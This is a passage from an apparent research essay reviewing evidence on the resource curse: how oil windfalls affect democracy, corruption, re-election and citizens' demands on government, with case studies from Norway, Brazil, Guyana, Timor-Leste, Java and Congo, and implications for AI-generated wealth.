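Abundance might also make the powerful less dangerous. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill attributed the rarity of rebellions in rich democracies to people having too much to lose. A simple example shows how strong this effect could be if well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. Suppose a coup would leave a participant with $1 trillion if it succeeded and $1,000 if it failed. Someone who starts with $1 billion would expect to benefit from joining only if the chance of success were above two-thirds, while for someone who starts with $100,000 the threshold would be 22 percent.

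This assumes that the billionaire can keep his money by staying out of the coup. Fear of losing it can give him a reason to join, even if he wants no more than he did before. If he thinks there is an even chance that a rival will leave him with $1,000 unless he acts first, he should join the coup if it has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding.

Shulman told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in 2024 that factions in a democracy follow the rules partly because the losers of an election don't expect the winners to mistreat them horribly. He said AI disrupts this by replacing people who might refuse to join a coup. Each faction would then have more to fear from losing, however rich it was.

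He was more hopeful on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he suggested that very fast change might push rivals toward peace. People tend to ignore a war that might come in fifty years. If AI squeezed centuries of change into a few years, the same war might come this year, and a treaty to prevent it would look much more attractive. The rivals would still need a way to check that nobody was cheating.

Security also removes one reason to give, because a ruler whose position is safe no longer needs to pay people to stay quiet. The abundance view therefore holds only if whoever controls the wealth is secure enough not to fight and still cares enough to keep giving.

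### Which premises can researchers test?

Researchers can check whether people give away a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. The best evidence would come from tracking the same people before and after a sudden gain, such as founders whose company stock rises sharply, because comparing rich people with poorer ones mixes the effect of money with the character of people who get rich. A constant share would support the second formula, and a share that rises steeply beyond some level of wealth would support the first.

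Researchers can also vary the price of doing good, for instance by matching donations, and see whether people cut their own spending to give more. If people don't, cheaper ways to help will make each gift more effective without making anyone more generous. The claim about security is harder to test, since countries with few coups are usually both rich and well governed.

Today's billionaires cannot buy another thousand years of life or an army that needs no soldiers, which only AI might make possible. Their giving therefore cannot show what they would do for strangers if they could spend the money on those things instead.

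## The case that existing institutions decide

On the institutions view, how the powerful use new wealth depends less on what they need or want than on the institutions around them. New money gives officials more to steal as well as more to share, and courts, auditors, tax offices and elections determine how much stealing they can get away with. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2005), in *Cursed by resources or institutions?*, ask readers to imagine a valuable resource turning up in both Afghanistan, then dominated by warlords, and Switzerland. The same windfall would strengthen whatever was already there, perhaps the warlords in Afghanistan and the schools in Switzerland.

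### Norway before and after oil

In *The Paradox of Plenty*, the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl showed that governments as different as those of Venezuela, Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia chose similar paths during the oil booms of the 1970s and got similarly disappointing results. The rulers had so little in common that their characters probably don't explain the similarity. Karl looked instead at their states, including how coherent the bureaucracy was and how centralized the government was. She later wrote, in *The Political Challenge of Escaping the Resource Curse* (2007), that oil is "merely a black viscous material" and that the trouble comes from the arrangements people build around it.

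Norway had built its political institutions long before the first big North Sea oil discovery in 1969. It had a constitution from 1814, governments that answered to parliament from 1884 and votes for both men and women from 1913. Norwegians had lived for centuries on fish, timber and shipping, and early in the twentieth century they began exporting metals made with cheap hydropower, according to *The Integration of the Norwegian Oil Economy into the World Economy* (2011). *The Nordic Exception* credits a 1909 concession law with entrenching state control over natural resources. The law also gave officials decades of practice in dealing with companies that wanted to exploit those resources.

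Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, quote Karl's two explanations for what followed. Norway's institutions resisted the temptation to develop the oil too fast, corrected bad decisions and "controlled the spread of rent-seeking behavior". Norway was also already prosperous, so its government felt no great need for new revenue. A poor country with equally good institutions might have found it harder to wait.

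Norway's parliament created an oil fund in 1990, and the government made its first deposit in 1996. The state's oil income goes into the fund, which invests only abroad. Under a guideline dating from 2001, the government should spend, on average over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered its estimate to 3 percent in 2017. The fund was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025, or roughly $360,000 per Norwegian, so 3 percent of it comes to about $60 billion a year. A parliamentary majority could drop the guideline, which has lasted because the main parties have kept to it.

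The rule also means that most of the budget comes from taxes, so the government still needs its taxpayers. Norway's success therefore fits the dependence view nearly as well as the institutions view, and one country cannot show which is right.

### Grabbers and producers

*Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) models why the same rent helps some countries and hurts others. In the model, each entrepreneur either runs a business or becomes a "grabber", who goes after the rent full time through bribery, connections or force. Institutions are grabber-friendly if a person gets more of the rent by giving up production, and producer-friendly if it takes a real business to get much of it, for example because officials award contracts honestly.

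Suppose a producer gets λ dollars of rent for every dollar a grabber gets. If λ is 0, grabbers take all the rent, and if λ is 1, grabbing brings no advantage. Everyone sticks to production as long as λ is at least

R / (R + P),

where R is the total rent and P is the total profit that entrepreneurs would make if all of them produced. If P is 90 and the rent is 10, producers need only 10 cents for each dollar a grabber gets. If the rent rises to 90 they need 50 cents, and if it rises to 810 they need 90 cents. Institutions that cope with a small windfall may therefore fail under a large one. Below the threshold, more rent makes the whole country poorer, because each person who leaves production also shrinks the market for the firms that remain, which drives out still more of them.

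The three economists tested this on growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They scored institutions from 0 to 1 on such things as corruption, the rule of law and the risk that the government would seize property. Among countries scoring 0.5, a country whose resource exports were larger by 10 percent of national income grew about 0.66 percentage points a year more slowly. This effect disappeared at a score of 0.93, which only 15 countries reached, including Norway, Canada, Australia and the United States. When they counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland, the threshold fell to 0.60 and 33 countries reached it. The data therefore support the general pattern much better than any particular cutoff. The results also concern only growth, and a country can grow quickly while its people have no say in how it is run.

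Hodler, Lechner and Raschky (2023), in *Institutions and the resource curse*, studied how institutions shape the effects of mining in 3,800 districts in sub-Saharan Africa, using light at night as a sign of economic activity. Mining did more for development and led to less conflict in countries with better institutions. But when the world price of a district's minerals rose, the effects were similar whether institutions were good or bad. Perhaps institutions matter most when people first decide who gets what, and less when an existing asset becomes more valuable.

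### When oil calms the rich

Oil might help democracy in some places. The political scientist Thad Dunning, in *Crude Democracy* (2008), starts from rich people's fear that poor voters will tax them. If oil pays for schools and pensions, voters don't need to tax the rich so heavily, and the rich have less reason to back a coup. But oil also gives people more reason to seize the state. In Dunning's theory, the balance between these effects depends on how unequal the country's non-oil economy is.

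A made-up example shows why. Suppose a country's income is 100, the rich earn 60 of it, and voters want public spending of 30. Without oil, everyone pays 30 percent in tax, and a coup that ended taxes would save the rich 18. Oil revenue of 20 lets the tax fall to 10 percent, so a coup would save them 6. If the coup also got them 8 of the oil revenue, after paying off the army, their total reward would be 14, down from 18 without oil. If the rich earned only 20, the same oil would raise the reward from 6 to 10.

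Venezuela fits this view for part of its history. In a review of *Crude Nation*, Musgrave points out that experts rated the country most democratic when its oil income was high, and that its rating began to slide when oil prices slumped in the 1990s. Prices soared in the 2000s under Hugo Chávez, and Venezuela became even less democratic.

The theory also works only if the rich don't own the oil. The rich would own the AI, so using AI income to pay for everybody's schools would mean taxing the same people whose fear of taxes oil income is supposed to reduce.

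### What happened when the money arrived

Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because politicians influence how much oil their country looks for and pumps. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) tries to get around this by comparing each of 12 oil countries with a weighted average of countries without big discoveries. The weights were chosen so that the average matched the oil country's earlier record on democracy and its other characteristics. The comparison covers the period after discoveries peaked and new finds started to become rarer.

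On average, the oil countries ended up 8 percent less democratic than their stand-ins. India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic before the peak, showed no significant change. The institutions view predicts this, but the evidence comes from very few democracies. Gabon also avoided the decline, but it was going through political reforms at the time. Because of the choice of date, the study shows how rulers behave when they expect the oil to run down, which may differ from how they behave when they first become rich from it.

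Bhavnani and colleagues studied a case closer to an experiment. A 1997 Brazilian law divides oil royalties among municipalities using a formula based on the world oil price, the local population and the wells' location relative to each municipality's coastline. Mayors control none of these. The offshore wells are hundreds of miles out and companies service them from a single port, so the oil affected nearly every other town only through the municipal budget. Brazil's oil output more than doubled between 1996 and 2012, and the median municipality's royalties tripled after inflation.

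The researchers followed 939 coastal municipalities through four mayoral elections, from 2000 to 2012. They stopped there because a 2013 law required municipalities to spend the royalties on education and health. Because local politics might affect onshore production, they used only the differences in royalties that the offshore formula could explain. They compared each municipality with itself over time and accounted for mayors who had reached their term limit. To measure institutions, they used the taxes each municipality collected in 2000 as a share of its economy, reasoning that a municipality able to collect property tax is probably competent at other things too.

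Voters re-elected the mayor in about 30 percent of these elections. A one-standard-deviation rise in royalties raised the mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points where tax collection was one standard deviation below average. It had no detectable effect where tax collection was one standard deviation above average. The effect was statistically clear only in the roughly 60 percent of municipalities that collected less than about 4 percent of local output in taxes.

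Re-election is not bad in itself, and Brazilian mayors lose unusually often, but how these mayors won is more worrying. In the municipalities with the weakest tax collection, a 10 percent rise in royalties raised administrative spending by about half a percent, and town halls hired slightly more people. A one-standard-deviation rise in royalties also increased turnout by 1.5 percentage points. Health and education spending followed the same pattern in these municipalities as in those with stronger tax collection, so voters don't seem to have been rewarding better services. The mayors also didn't face fewer or less qualified opponents.

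Bhavnani and colleagues conclude that mayors bought support with jobs and favors, a small-scale form of co-optation. Some of the evidence is thin. Mayors' parties spent more on campaigns, and their votes were more concentrated in particular neighborhoods, as one would expect if local fixers were delivering them, but neither result was statistically significant. In a 2010 survey that covered only some of the municipalities, people in weak municipalities with more oil money were more likely to say that a politician had offered them something for their vote.

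Tax collection is a problematic measure of institutions because a town hall that collects a lot of tax also needs its taxpayers, so the dependence view predicts the same result. The researchers also tried counting the local councils that let residents monitor schools, policing and planning, and got a consistent result. This favors the institutions view, although the council data start only in 2005, years after the oil money began to arrive. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for AI, because auditors and councils could keep working after most people had lost their wages, but a tax office that depended on taxing those wages could not.

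### Two countries that don't fit

Rival parties in Timor-Leste have repeatedly won elections and taken over peacefully, even though the country's history and reliance on oil made disaster seem likely. After centuries as a neglected Portuguese colony and 24 years of brutal Indonesian occupation, it became independent in 2002 with hardly a working state, and oil soon paid for most public spending. It set up an oil fund in 2005 with a 3 percent limit on withdrawals, but governments have exceeded the limit in almost every year since 2009, often to fund public jobs, contracts and generous payments to veterans.

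*Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) credits an independence movement whose leaders believed in democracy and had wide public support, along with constructive help from abroad. No party was strong enough to write the constitution alone, so the parties agreed on a parliamentary system with proportional representation, which made it hard for anyone to take all the power.

Guyana was already a democracy when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. But its government lost a confidence vote in 2018 and delayed the required election for over a year. After the vote in March 2020, its allies tried to alter the count, and the president took five months to concede. Swenson and Schmoll, who interviewed 11 politicians, diplomats and other observers, blame problems much older than the oil discovery. A former auditor general told them that "oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same".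 Guyanese parties divide along ethnic lines, and the presidency goes to whichever list wins the most votes, so the losers get very little. The party that refused to leave office had also rigged elections decades earlier.

They also found little sign that the government was using oil money to buy support or frighten people. Public employment rose only from 22 percent of the workforce in 2017 to 23 percent in 2021. But pumping began in December 2019, so there had been little time for a hiring spree. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Guyana* that the bitterness of the 2020 election was unsurprising, since the winner would have far more money to spend for years to come. Both accounts could be right, with oil adding to what the voting system already made the losing side give up.

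Guyana created a strict oil fund in 2019. A new government loosened the rules two years later and raised the withdrawal limits sharply in 2024. The politicians such a fund is meant to restrain usually write its rules, so a similar fund for AI wealth may not restrain a government by itself.

These cases suggest that parties' willingness to give up power matters more than the quality of the bureaucracy or the fund. That willingness is hard to judge in advance, because the best evidence that leaders believe in democracy is that they leave when they lose. Timor-Leste is a good counterexample to the claim that institutions must be old and efficient before the money comes. It doesn't refute the claim that institutions matter, because its electoral system is itself an institution, even if a new one.

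### Can the money wear institutions down?

The main objection to the institutions view is that it treats institutions as fixed, although a windfall may slowly ruin them. *The “Resource Curse”* (Clase, 2026) describes a mathematical model by Nusrat Molla and two colleagues at Princeton. In the model, public institutions turn resource income into schools and infrastructure, which other industries need. Extraction weakens those institutions, so less of the income becomes schools and infrastructure, and other industries shrink. The region then depends even more on extraction, which weakens its institutions further.

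Places that start with educated people and strong communities are much more likely to avoid this trap. Yet even a temporary shock, such as a fall in commodity prices, can push a healthy, diversified economy into it, and getting out is difficult. The model explains how such a trap could work but doesn't measure how often real countries fall into one. For one part of the process, Molla cites evidence that each additional 1 percent of GDP a country earns from resources is associated with a 0.2 percentage point drop in taxes as a share of GDP.

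Mehlum and colleagues had already considered this in 2005 and answered that the quality of institutions is decisive whether or not resources affect it. If bad institutions are easier to dismantle, the damage will be worst in countries that were badly run to begin with, and the gap between them and countries like Norway will widen. Norway has produced oil for more than fifty years and is still a stable democracy, so their answer seems a good one for oil.

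It is less reassuring about a much larger windfall. In the paper's formula, institutions must meet a standard of R / (R + P), where R is the rent and P is the profit that people can make by producing things themselves. Transformative AI could raise R while reducing P. If R were 99 and P were 1, a producer would need 99 cents of rent for every dollar a grabber got, so even a slight advantage to grabbing would draw people into it. Norway never had to meet a standard that high, because most Norwegians could still earn a good living outside the oil industry.

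## Does money not raised from citizens weaken accountability?

Norway's government takes in a great deal of oil money and still answers to its people. Political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about how unusual that is. They disagree about the political resource curse, the claim that resource wealth, especially oil, makes governments less democratic, more corrupt or more prone to conflict.

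The usual explanation is that people who pay little tax ask little of their government, so officials go unwatched, stay in office longer and steal more. Comparing countries can show whether governments with oil tend to last longer, but it reveals little about what their citizens were thinking. To learn that, researchers have had to go to particular towns and villages, and in one case follow tax collectors from door to door.

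### Comparing countries

Ross's 2001 study covered 113 countries in every year from 1971 to 1997. He measured democracy with the Polity scale, a 21-point index of how openly a country chooses its leaders and how much it constrains them. Smith and Waldner report in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that countries with larger fuel exports relative to their economies scored lower, whichever other national characteristics Ross took into account. Ross read this as evidence that growing reliance on oil makes a country less democratic. But the same pattern could appear if oil only helped existing autocracies survive, which is closer to what earlier writers on the Middle East had claimed.

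His measure of oil, which was based on exports, was also flawed. A poor country exports most of its oil because its people can't afford to burn it. Ross (2015), *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, notes that the United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria but used it at home. A high export share may therefore be a sign of poverty, and poor countries are less often democratic for other reasons. Many later studies instead use the value of the oil a country produces per person.

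With better measures, the evidence suggests that oil helps autocracies survive. Ross's review found strong support for this claim, though only under certain conditions, and researchers disagree about what those are. Among countries that began under authoritarian rule, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Ahmadov pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

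The size of the effect is less clear. Ross describes Ahmadov's result as "nontrivial", while Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, call it small. The effect was more negative in the Middle East and North Africa, and positive in Latin America. Pooling studies also can't remove a mistake they all share. If something else makes countries both autocratic and reliant on oil, all 246 estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

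### What the sceptics found

Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that countries differ in lasting ways that nobody can measure fully, such as their colonial history. A comparison between Saudi Arabia and Denmark therefore mixes these differences with any effect of oil. To avoid this, Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using records that went back as far as 1800. If oil harms democracy, Venezuela should have become less democratic as it came to rely more on oil.

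They mostly didn't find that resource income weakened democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, 19 tended to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. In statistical tests, they found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarianism, and many of the results suggested a "resource blessing", meaning that greater reliance went with more democracy.

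Reliance on oil may also be partly a choice. Menaldo and other scholars stress how much a state is able to do. Building a tax system is slow and costly, and citizens who pay taxes are likely to insist on a say in return. A weak government that can sell oil has good reason to pump as much as it can instead. Its weakness would then explain both the oil income and the lack of democracy.

Ross replies that bad government reduces oil production, because investors avoid lawless and unstable countries. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometer as developing countries. If so, a researcher who ignored this effect would underestimate the curse. This is a good answer for how much oil a country produces, but a weaker one for how much it relies on oil, since a badly run state may also fail to develop anything else it could tax.

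### What changed in the 1970s

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and objected that comparing a country only with its own past leaves out the control group. An oil state may become somewhat more democratic as its oil income rises and still be held back by oil, if countries without oil are democratizing faster. Similarly, a doctor who gave a drug to every patient and saw most of them recover couldn't tell whether the drug had helped.

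Andersen and Ross also thought that two centuries of data were less useful than they seem. No country produced any oil before 1860, and Mexico in 1918 was the first to produce at least $100 worth per person in a year. For decades after that, a few Western companies, the Seven Sisters, took most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Those countries' governments took control in the 1970s by seizing the companies' assets or forcing the companies to accept new contracts. One study they cite put the governments' share of oil profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974.

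If oil money protects rulers, it should have started to do so around that time. The table shows a country's yearly chance of becoming democratic.

| Period | Oil income under $100 per person | Over $100 | Oil income under $500 per person | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Small differences in a country's yearly chance of becoming democratic add up. Over 22 years, a yearly chance of 3.70 percent gives it a 56 percent chance of doing so at least once, while a yearly chance of 1.56 percent gives it a 29 percent chance. Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's own statistical model and found that oil held democracy back in the later period.

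Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove nationalization was the cause, because they lack reliable data on it. Oil prices also jumped twice in the 1970s, which would have enriched governments even under the old contracts. And the rate for countries with more than $100 of oil per person hardly changed after 1980, while the rate for everyone else more than doubled. Perhaps oil can hold back democracy only where there is some movement toward it. Smith and Waldner describe a similar pattern in Africa, where reliance on resources made little difference until 1990, when the end of the Cold War set off reforms across the continent.

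The estimated effect is also fairly modest. With the break set at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person, which is one standard deviation, lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. With the break set at 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross calculated that oil explained about 3 percent of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. They thought these models understated the effect because they included democracies, which oil may not harm.

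Blanco and colleagues used different methods and found no robust post-1980 effect. But they studied only oil producers, so they had no control group of countries without oil. For the Polity scale, they also had to drop nine countries whose scores never changed, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Libya and the United Arab Emirates. This was reasonable for a study of changes over time, but if oil helps autocracies survive, one would expect some oil producers to stay autocratic for decades.

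Smith and Waldner argue that the small oil monarchies on the eastern side of the Arabian Peninsula pose a different problem, survivorship bias, which arises when the data leave out cases that disappeared. Suppose there were once ten equally autocratic sheikhdoms, five with oil and five without, and larger neighbors absorbed the five without. A list of today's countries would include only the five with oil, so oil would seem to go with autocracy even if it had no effect on how anyone ruled.

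After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no general curse, and they think oil may even have helped some new democracies stabilize. Their regional comparison casts doubt on any universal rule. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, Middle Eastern ones have stayed firmly autocratic, African ones have mostly made some progress and then stalled, and Southeast Asian ones have split between democracy and autocracy. But the Gulf monarchies also have the highest oil income per person. If the curse requires a very large windfall, it should be easiest to see there, and removing their influence from the data makes it harder to detect.

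The argument about nationalization matters for AI because companies, not governments, currently collect most of the income. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little to protect autocrats while foreign firms kept the profits. AI income might likewise do little to protect a government until that government taxed the companies heavily or took them over. But private ownership doesn't seem to remove the problem entirely. Smith and Waldner describe research on American states since the late 1920s, where private companies owned the oil and coal. States with more oil and coal income had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor.

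### Politicians who win and money that goes missing

Studies disagree about how oil affects national democracies. In Ross's review, some find that it makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poorer ones. These results are hard to reconcile, partly because few oil-rich democracies have collapsed.

The evidence is more consistent within democracies and partial democracies. Ross lists seven studies of local or state politics in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States, all of which found that a windfall tends to keep elected officials in office longer. In Brazil, the advantage from oil money lasted for only one election, which fits Ross's suggestion that a temporary windfall may make rulers popular for a while but not protect them once the money declines. He notes that one can call longer terms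 either stability or a loss of accountability.

Evidence on corruption helps decide between the two readings. Brollo and co-authors studied federal grants to Brazilian towns, which resemble windfalls because local people do not pay for them directly. They compared towns just above and just below the cutoffs that set grant sizes, so the towns should have been alike in most other ways. According to Ross, a 10 percent rise in grants raised the corruption found by federal auditors by 10 to 12 percentage points. The auditors chose towns at random rather than in response to complaints. In towns with more grant money, mayors won re-election more often and candidates for mayor were less educated.

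Another study of Brazil, by Caselli and Michaels, examined oil revenue instead. Towns that received more of it reported spending more on public services, but much of the money went missing. Ross thinks it probably went to patronage and embezzlement. In mining regions of India, rising world mineral prices helped candidates with criminal records win elections.

These findings are about theft, and they don't show that every part of government gets worse. Kennedy and Tiede tested 19 measures of institutional quality across countries and found little evidence that oil harmed them. Politics also affects how much officials can take. When oil and gas income rose in autocracies, deposits from those countries in foreign tax havens rose too, but this did not happen in democracies.

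### When the oil runs down

If oil money makes rulers less accountable to their people, losing it should make them more accountable again. Andersen, Hamang and Ross tested this in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), using 36 countries whose oil production peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then declined for at least ten years. They measured democracy with the Polyarchy index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the fairness of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. In their sample, scores ranged from 0.013 for Saudi Arabia in the 1970s to 0.92 for Denmark in the early 1990s.

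They used an event study, which lines countries up by the number of years before or after some event instead of by date. Their equation was

Y(c,t) = α(c) + γ(t) + Σ β(R) × 1[R years from the peak] + error.

Y is the democracy score of country c in year t. The term α(c) stands for the country's permanent differences from the others, and γ(t) for changes that affected the whole group in that calendar year. After accounting for both, β(R) is the average difference between a country's score R years from its peak and its score in the year before the peak.

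Suppose a country scored 0.30 just before its peak and 0.45 fifteen years later. If the scores of oil producers in general rose by 0.05 over the same years, the country gained about 0.10, or 10 points, relative to the trend.

In the ten years before the peak, the average difference stayed within half a point of zero. It then rose to about 5 points five years after the peak, 7 after ten and 9 after fifteen. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries had gained. The 22 countries that peaked after 1980 gained about 13 points in fifteen years, roughly the gap between Denmark and Chile in 2019. The 14 that peaked earlier gained about 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. This fits the argument that oil began to matter politically in the 1970s.

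Scores were flat before the peak. If democratic reformers had been gaining ground for years and then let the oil industry shrink, scores should have started rising before the peak. The date of a country's peak is also hard to predict, because it depends on hundreds of decisions and accidents in separate oil fields, of which Nigeria alone had 201.

Other changes followed in a plausible order. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percent of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common, and elections became more competitive. Repression stayed the same for about a decade, then fell sharply. These changes suggest that rulers became less able or less willing to resist.

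It does not show whether governments needed taxpayers again and made concessions to get their money, as Bates and Lien would predict, or simply ran short of money to pay soldiers and supporters. Citizens gained in both cases, but only in the first did they gain because the government needed their money.

The estimates are also less precise than they look. The 95 percent range for the 9-point gain runs from about 3 to 15 points. Larger producers that peaked after 1980 gained about 20 points, but there were only six of them, so their lead over smaller producers could be due to chance. When Andersen and colleagues compared the post-1980 group with countries that had no oil, they found that the producers had been falling further behind on democracy until the peak and then stopped doing so. That is encouraging, but a 13-point gain suggests a larger improvement. The Center for Global Development,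 the think tank that published the study, still listed it as a working paper in April 2026.

Other events at the same time may also explain the results. Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries with a major event near the peak, such as a coup in Nigeria or the Arab Spring in Egypt, and got similar results without them. Those 13 do not include Hungary, Romania or Albania, where communist governments fell around 1990. Hungary had one of the largest gains in the study, and its oil wells probably had little to do with it. Andersen and colleagues found that removing any one country made little difference, but they don't report a test that excludes all three former communist countries together.

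The result does not seem to depend on the Gulf monarchies. When Andersen and colleagues also dropped the least democratic countries (Angola, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia) and the five most democratic, the estimates hardly changed. This counts against Smith and Waldner's view that the curse occurs overwhelmingly on the Arabian Peninsula, although Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates remained in the sample.

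It probably doesn't conflict with Masi and Ricciuti's finding that oil countries became less democratic after their discoveries peaked. A country usually keeps pumping more oil for years after its biggest finds, so they were probably looking mostly at years when the money was still coming in.

Falls in oil prices have had less consistent effects than falls in production. Vlaskamp's *Pathways to instability* examines 29 oil-rich countries in the 1980s, when the price of a barrel fell from about $37 to under $20. Some became unstable, while others were barely affected. The unstable countries all depended heavily on oil but earned little from it per person, and each also had extensive patronage, fairly generous public services or considerable political freedom. Vlaskamp cites other research finding that oil-rich autocracies usually survive such slumps, and that when one falls, another autocracy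 tends to replace it.

A ruler can get through a few bad years with savings or loans, but not indefinitely if the oil is running out. This may be why short-term changes in oil income show little effect on democracy in most studies. A temporary slump in AI companies' profits would therefore probably not make a government depend on its people again. Even a lasting slump would restore people's leverage only if they could still earn income for the government to tax.

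### Does paying tax make people demand more?

None of this shows that citizens' attitudes to taxes play a role, because oil money might keep a ruler in power in other ways. It could pay for more police, or make office so valuable that he fights harder to keep it. Survey evidence gives the tax explanation some support. Ross cites a study of 15 African countries by McGuirk, who found that as resource income rose, people thought the government was enforcing taxes less strictly and showed less demand for democracy. But many other things change during a resource boom, and some of them could explain this result.

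In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) used an experiment to isolate the role of taxation. The participants were 1,863 randomly chosen people in 93 villages in Blora, a resource-rich district of Java that gets most of its budget from outside the district. One group paid a simulated tax to the district government and heard what share of its budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard what share came from windfalls. Both groups lived under the same government with the same budget, so only their view of it could differ.

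The experiment ran in the months before a 2010 election for district head. Paler asked people about their views and let them send postcards, which took a little effort and so were a better sign of commitment than survey answers. People who had paid the tax were more willing to monitor the government and more likely to withdraw support from the incumbent, but not clearly more willing to take part in politics. The windfall group was less interested in finding out what the government did, but no more tolerant of waste when they heard about it.

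This last result suggests that windfalls make people pay less attention to their government without making them care less about it. Paler also told some villagers how the district had spent its money. They became more politically active and less supportive of the incumbent only if the news was worse than they had expected in at least one respect. Telling people what officials do with a windfall might therefore replace some of the vigilance that taxes would have produced, if somebody has the information and is free to publish it.

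In 2022, other researchers re-ran the data and code from Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, four of them only approximately, according to FORRT's online record of replications. They checked the calculations but did not repeat the experiment with new participants.

A simulated tax is also milder than a visit from a real collector. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel studied real tax collection in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government tried for the first time to collect property tax from most of the city's residents. It agreed to choose at random which of 356 neighborhoods its collectors would visit. The collectors registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the wall of the house and asked for the money on the spot. In the other neighborhoods, owners were still supposed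 to pay at the tax ministry, but almost nobody did.

The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. It also made people more politically active. In the taxed neighborhoods, about 5 percentage points more residents attended town hall meetings with officials or dropped an anonymous evaluation of the government into a box downtown. This was a rise of 31 percent, which implies that about 16 percent did so elsewhere. The average participant gave up roughly a day's household income in transport and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors came, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

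Registered people were more likely to take part, but those who had paid the tax were no more likely to do so than those who had not. If people demanded more because they felt entitled to something for their money, payers should have been more active. Weigel thinks bargaining explains the pattern best, because people learned from registration that the government wanted something they could withhold. One resident complained that erosion was threatening the neighborhood while the government did nothing, and asked, "so why should we pay?" But some payers also took part, even though they could no longer threaten to withhold that year's tax.

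Residents of taxed neighborhoods also came to believe that the government collected more money, wasted less of it and had more responsibility for public services. They may have spoken up partly because they now thought it could do something. A visit from a competent official might have had some of this effect even without a tax. The experiment compared taxed and untaxed people, and neither group saw the government receive a new windfall. It also measured what citizens did but did not measure whether the government then repaired any roads.

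Alvarado et al. (2024) are more doubtful that the source of the money is what matters. They cite recent research suggesting that accountability depends on what people expect the government to do with its revenue, and that taxes may matter only by changing those expectations. In a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, they kept the size of the budget the same and varied its source and how strongly people were encouraged to see it as their own. They found it easier to create a sense of ownership over taxes than over windfalls, but many people knew little about the taxes they paid, which weakened that sense. Paler likewise found that her tax treatment worked by making people think taxes supplied more of the budget, which made them feel the money was theirs.

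A tax that nobody notices may therefore do little for accountability. Sales taxes, for instance, are hidden in the price of food and fuel. A poor country could collect a lot of revenue this way while its citizens still think of the budget as somebody else's money.

### Which links hold

The strongest evidence is that windfalls increase corruption, because the data from Brazil cover towns that differed mainly in how much they received and come from audits the towns had not requested. There is also fairly strong evidence that windfalls help local politicians win re-election and have helped autocracies stay in power since about 1980. Whether oil brings down national democracies remains an open question. Taxes seem to make some people more watchful or more vocal, but the experiments cover only a few places and mostly end before the government has had to respond.

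The stronger links could hold even if the tax link failed. A mayor with a larger budget can steal more from it even if voters are just as watchful, and a dictator can hire more police whatever his subjects think about taxes. So a small tax on everyone would not remove all the effects of a windfall, even if it made people more watchful.

A token tax would also give citizens less leverage in a country that lived on AI income. The residents of Kananga could ask why they should pay because the provincial government needed their money. A government that already had all the money it wanted could stop collecting the tax instead of answering them.

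## Why some rulers who do not need their people still provide for them

Oil money can free a ruler from depending on his people without making him neglect them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor around 1970. In each country, an autocrat took power in the 1970s and ruled for at least thirty years. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person. Yet child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) tries to explain the difference.

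The comparison makes Oman look somewhat better than it should, because Equatorial Guinea became a major oil producer only in the 1990s and had less time to spend the money. But Equatorial Guinea's infant death rate was still above the sub-Saharan average in 2010, after more than a decade of oil income.

Eibl and Hertog expect an oil-rich ruler whom nobody threatens to share the money with a small circle, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predicted. They expect him to spend more on the public when an organized movement with mass support tries to take over the central government, because schools and clinics may win over the people the movement hopes to recruit. If the threat comes from a rival prince, the ruler can deal with it more cheaply by paying off a few relatives.

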